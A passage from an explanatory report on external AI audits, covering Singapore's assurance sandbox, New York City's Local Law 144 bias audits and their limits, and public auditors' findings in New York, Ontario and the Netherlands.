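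SoftServe, a consulting firm, compared the application's answers with experts' answers for about 100 past reports, and scored the facts separately from the recommendation. Some recommendations were right even though the facts behind them were wrong, because several findings can lead to the same advice. If SoftServe had scored only the recommendations, it would have missed these errors. The same kind of error could give another patient the wrong follow-up date.

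The work took about 30 hours of the two teams' time, so an outside test doesn't have to be a large project. But 100 reports are too few for a hospital that wants to stop checking summaries. Even if only five had contained errors, the true error rate could have been as high as about 11%. The test also used past reports in a separate computing environment, so it did not measure what doctors do with the summaries.

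The hospital and SoftServe kept the results confidential. The programme that followed, a "sandbox", opened in July 2025 and offers tests lasting up to three months, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The foundation tries to match deployers with testers. At least some testers worked for free in the earlier rounds but may now charge the deployer, and the government has been working on a partial subsidy, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). Under the sandbox's rules, participants publish their testing methods but not their results, which regulators see only if a participant requests it.

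Confidentiality probably attracts organisations that would otherwise avoid outside testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 further cases for 2026, including a second application at Changi General Hospital. But patients and customers never see the results and can't use them, so the arrangement works more like internal evaluation with expert help than an audit that holds an organisation to account.

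Several participants wanted a system to get the same result whichever firm tests it, and asked for testers to be accredited. The AI Verify Foundation has since set up a programme that accredits testing firms for 12 months at no charge, and has announced the first accredited firms. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that the assessment does not cover differences between deployments, problems in connecting to other systems, or changes after the test. These are common reasons why accuracy in use differs from accuracy in a test, so a buyer that hires an accredited firm may still have to ask separately for a test on its own cases.

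### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What the public sees | Does the auditor measure accuracy in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO framework, when GAO does the audit | Taxpayers | Not the audited agency | Normally the report | Not necessarily; mostly reviews the agency's tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation | The organisation | The certificate | No |
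| EU notified body | The developer | The developer, with exceptions such as police systems | Little; audit reports go to the developer | No; tests the developer's product |
| Standards board of Manheim and colleagues | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules |
| Continuous auditing of Vadlamani and colleagues | Depends on who uses it | Depends on who uses it | Depends on who uses it | Yes, if true answers are available |
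| Singapore pilot | Participants; some testers worked for free | The foundation pairs the two sides | A case study without results | Partly; tests the real application, mostly on prepared cases |

No proposal in the table guarantees a published accuracy figure measured on live cases by an auditor the audited party did not choose. A public buyer could get one by contract, as New South Wales got access to information. The housing office's contract could give the city's auditor the right to sample the logs at any time, publish the counts and repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model.

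The auditor could sample 200 of the 861 requests the system flags in a month and 1,600 of the 9,139 it doesn't. Engineers could label these in only 90 hours, at three minutes each. They would expect to find about 20 urgent requests in the unflagged sample, enough to show that the system misses well over 10% of urgent requests.

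## What audit laws and public auditors have achieved

New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial AI systems, so it offers the longest record of what such a requirement achieves. Its law covers tools that screen job applicants. When researchers checked 391 employers, only 18 had posted an audit. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but the law does not require anyone to test whether the people selected can do the job. Government audit offices get more answers from the bodies they examine, but so far those bodies have responded with more promises than measurements of accuracy.

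### New York City's law on hiring tools

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

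The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the law to tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weights more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 30% therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and reverses these weights doesn't.

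The employer normally hires the auditor, who must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A vendor can also arrange one audit for many customers. An employer can rely on other customers' data if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool.

### A random tool can get a perfect ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the ratio for women 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The audit must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

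The ratio doesn't depend on whether the tool picks good workers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job that 100 of the men and 100 of the women would do well, and the tool selects 200 applicants for interviews.

| | Tool that picks at random (on average) | Tool that picks well |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 100 of 500 = 20% | 108 of 500 = 21.6% |
| Women selected | 100 of 500 = 20% | 92 of 500 = 18.4% |
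| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Selected applicants who would do the job well | 40 of 200 = 20% | 160 of 200 = 80% |

The random tool selects candidates no better than chance, but it has the better impact ratio. Neither tool could fail the audit, because the law sets no pass mark. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

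The department knew of this objection before it adopted the rules. A commenter in its *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* argued that an auditor can't evaluate bias without considering the validity of the scores, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to. The final rules still don't require evidence of validity.

The ratio can also miss bias. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often use a different cut-off. Suppose 250 of the 500 men and 250 of the 500 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, made up of 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.43.

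In a small group, selecting one more person can change the ratio considerably. The department's own sample audit includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but removes the smallest minorities from the results.

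### Few employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search by 155 Cornell University students, who looked for employers' audits and notices in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

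The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool or may have decided theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have sent notices by email, or had an audit done and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit or notice can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

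Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and the damages could far exceed the city's fines. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It didn't reply when the researchers contacted it, so its reasons are unknown.

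### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for more than a year and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios among 386, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits. An audit with every category has 23 ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues' study also covered a longer period than *Null Compliance*.

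Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. The missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but also assesses 30 people of unknown sex. If all 30 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Using similar assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

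The rules allow test data when there isn't enough data from actual use, and the city sets no requirements for how an auditor creates it. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some of these audits the applicants were invented and had random scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so they produce good ratios regardless of how the tool would score real people.

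Reports based on real applicants could also reveal little about the employer that posted them. The rules allow reports to combine data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the one that posted the report. Most of the data could come from other companies that used the tool for different jobs and with different cut-offs.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

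In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The state's auditors interviewed officials, examined complaint records and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

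The department had received very few complaints. It had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither review examined employers that had published nothing.

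The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical help from the city's technology office and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations by other means, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors found.

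These refusals matter more than the number of accepted recommendations suggests. A rejected applicant who received no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was used, so has no reason to complain. A better complaints system will therefore identify few of the employers that didn't notify candidates.

### Other states

Connecticut's rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, draw on New York's law but omit its audit requirement. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers there will have to give notice of the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. Courts hearing discrimination cases may consider evidence of bias testing, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily. In Illinois, HB 3773 has made it a civil rights violation since January 2026 to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory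 effect, whether or not anyone has audited the tool.

A separate Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most capable general models to have annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The law has no record to judge yet. It puts the duty on the party that controls the model, whereas New York's employers and their auditors often can't get the vendor's data. Even a thorough audit of a developer couldn't show how accurate a model is at a particular hospital unless the auditor also obtained that hospital's cases.

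### What happened after public auditors reported

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario made ten recommendations, five to the ministry in charge of the government's AI and five to Supply Ontario, which had approved the AI scribes. The two bodies accepted everything apart from one refusal, which is included in the table with the other replies most relevant to testing.

| Recommendation | Reply | Action reported by May 2026 |
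|---|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias and security more weight | Refused | None |
| Set minimum scores for them | Accepted for future AI purchases | None |
| Have scribe software make doctors confirm that they reviewed each note | Will study with vendors whether this is feasible | None |
| Get outside security reports from scribe vendors every year | Accepted | Included in all current contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing or do the tests | Accepted for future AI purchases | None |
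| Require live demonstrations | Accepted, but will only "consider" them | None |
| Check that vendors' tests cover enough people and reflect Ontario's population | Accepted | Phased launch of the identity-checking system, with more diverse testers |

In its reply on minimum scores, Supply Ontario mentioned only security and privacy as their purpose, so it may not set a minimum for accuracy. The auditors had also asked it to study other jurisdictions' standards for scribes and adopt the best practices. It promised instead to review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner.

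For the 20 scribes already approved, the only firm change is the yearly security report. None of the ten recommendations directly calls for measuring how accurate these scribes are in real consultations. Supply Ontario could therefore do everything it has agreed to without doctors learning how often their scribe records the wrong drug.

The ministry reported faster progress on other matters. It has blocked high-risk AI websites, and about 23,000 civil servants now use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot each month. Both are easier to achieve and measure than accuracy. The auditors have not checked the ministry's account but plan to do so in a follow-up report after two years.

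The Netherlands Court of Audit presented its 2024 investigation as a first insight into the government's use of AI. Its summary lists findings but no recommendations, so the investigation's effect can't be measured by counting accepted recommendations. Organisations didn't know how well 35% of their AI systems in use performed, and the Court could measure the effect by repeating its survey to see whether that share has fallen. GAO published its findings on the Pentagon only in October 2026, too recently to judge what the department will change.

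New York's State Comptroller has also audited the city's own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said officials were reviewing the recommendations and pointed out that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list could mean agencies are disclosing more of the tools they use, or that they are using more AI.

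Public auditors can learn this much because the law gives them access to a public body's records and staff, whereas the Cornell students could read only public web pages. In Ontario, the auditors read the bids and the evaluators' assessments and interviewed officials, and the ministry's managers stated in writing that they had handed over all the important information they knew of.

But this access is mostly limited to public bodies. The State Comptroller could examine the city's complaint records but judged the 32 companies by their published audits, which is one reason the 17 problems remain "potential". Ontario's auditors saw scribe vendors' documents because the vendors had submitted them to a government buyer. The auditors would not have had these documents for a scribe that a clinic bought elsewhere.

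### When an audit leads to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups. The researchers looked for consequences such as a redesigned or recalled product, a new company policy, a regulation or a ban. Some audits had them, but the researchers call such impact "fairly uncommon". Their academic sample came mainly from computing conferences and left out journals such as *Science* as well as work in economics and sociology, so it may miss some influential audits.

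Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: finding a harm to examine, setting a standard, measuring the system against it, and communicating the result to people who can act on it. New York's Local Law 144 is weak on setting a standard and communicating the result. It specifies a calculation but no acceptable result, and employers can post the result where few job seekers will find it. Auditors under contract to the organisation they audit typically try to limit its liability, so Birhane and colleagues class them as internal, a definition that covers most of New York's "independent" auditors.

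The earlier cases suggest that a bad result leads to change when somebody has to act on it or would lose by ignoring it. Amsterdam had set a date for deciding whether to keep its welfare fraud system, and scrapped it after the pilot. US agencies had to meet the April 2026 deadline or stop using high-impact AI, and the Department of Labor paused or ended the uses that fell short. The FTC could take Workado to court, and the company accepted an order that covered its advertising but didn't require a better detector.

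Epic's sepsis model may be an exception. No law required the Michigan researchers to test it, and they had no power over Epic. Yet a year after they published, Epic released a version that no longer relied on billing codes. The timing doesn't prove that the study caused the change, since Epic may already have been working on the new version. If the study did help, it was probably important that the researchers worked at a hospital that used the model, so they could compare its alerts with what had happened to patients. They also published a result that other customers could understand and try to reproduce.

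These cases are well known, so they can't be used to estimate how often audits succeed, but they do show that publishing a figure isn't enough. More than half of the New York audits contained a ratio below 0.8, but when Gerchick and colleagues wrote, they knew of no enforcement action by the department under the law.

### Weak enforcement or the wrong question?

New York's results may have been poor because the city barely enforced the law. Most test complaints were misdirected, the department rarely looked for violations, and employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't apply. In interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. If so, requiring employers to publish even this crude ratio would reveal a lot. The law has also given researchers public data on 116 audits that they would not otherwise have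 had.

The other explanation is that the audits measure the wrong thing. Even if perfect enforcement made every employer publish its impact ratios, a tool that picked people at random would still look excellent. An employer could also have a good ratio at the median score but a bad one at the cut-off it uses. An employer with a bad ratio could publish it and keep using the tool, unless somebody took action under another law.

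On accuracy, the second explanation is clearly right, because the law doesn't require anyone to test whether a tool picks good workers. Supporters could fairly reply that the city council wanted to expose discrimination, not to help employers hire better. On discrimination, both explanations are plausible. Weak enforcement explains why there are so few audits, and the choice of measure explains why the existing audits reveal so little about how each employer uses its tool.

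The department's promised improvements will not by themselves show which explanation is right, because a rise in published audits would fit both. What employers do after publishing would be better evidence. The city could choose 200 employers at random from those that use such tools, inspect half of them closely, and follow all 200 for two years. If the inspected employers repaired or dropped tools that treated groups unequally, and the others didn't, weak enforcement would have been the main problem. If the inspected employers published their ratios but kept the same tools, with the same gaps between groups, the problem would be what the law requires.

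A second experiment could keep enforcement the same but require some employers to report ratios at the cut-off they actually use, along with a measure of accuracy. To measure accuracy, an employer would have to learn about the people its tool rejects. Suppose a tool rejects 2,000 applicants. The employer could interview a random 100 of them together with 100 whom the tool selected, without telling the interviewers which were which. If the interviewers wanted to hire 35 of the selected applicants and 30 of the rejected ones, there would be little sign that the tool was helping. Interviewers can misjudge applicants, so the employer should also track how well the people it hires from each group do the job. If employers that had to report these figures replaced poor tools more often than employers that reported only the usual ratios, this would be good evidence that the law had been requiring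 the wrong figures.
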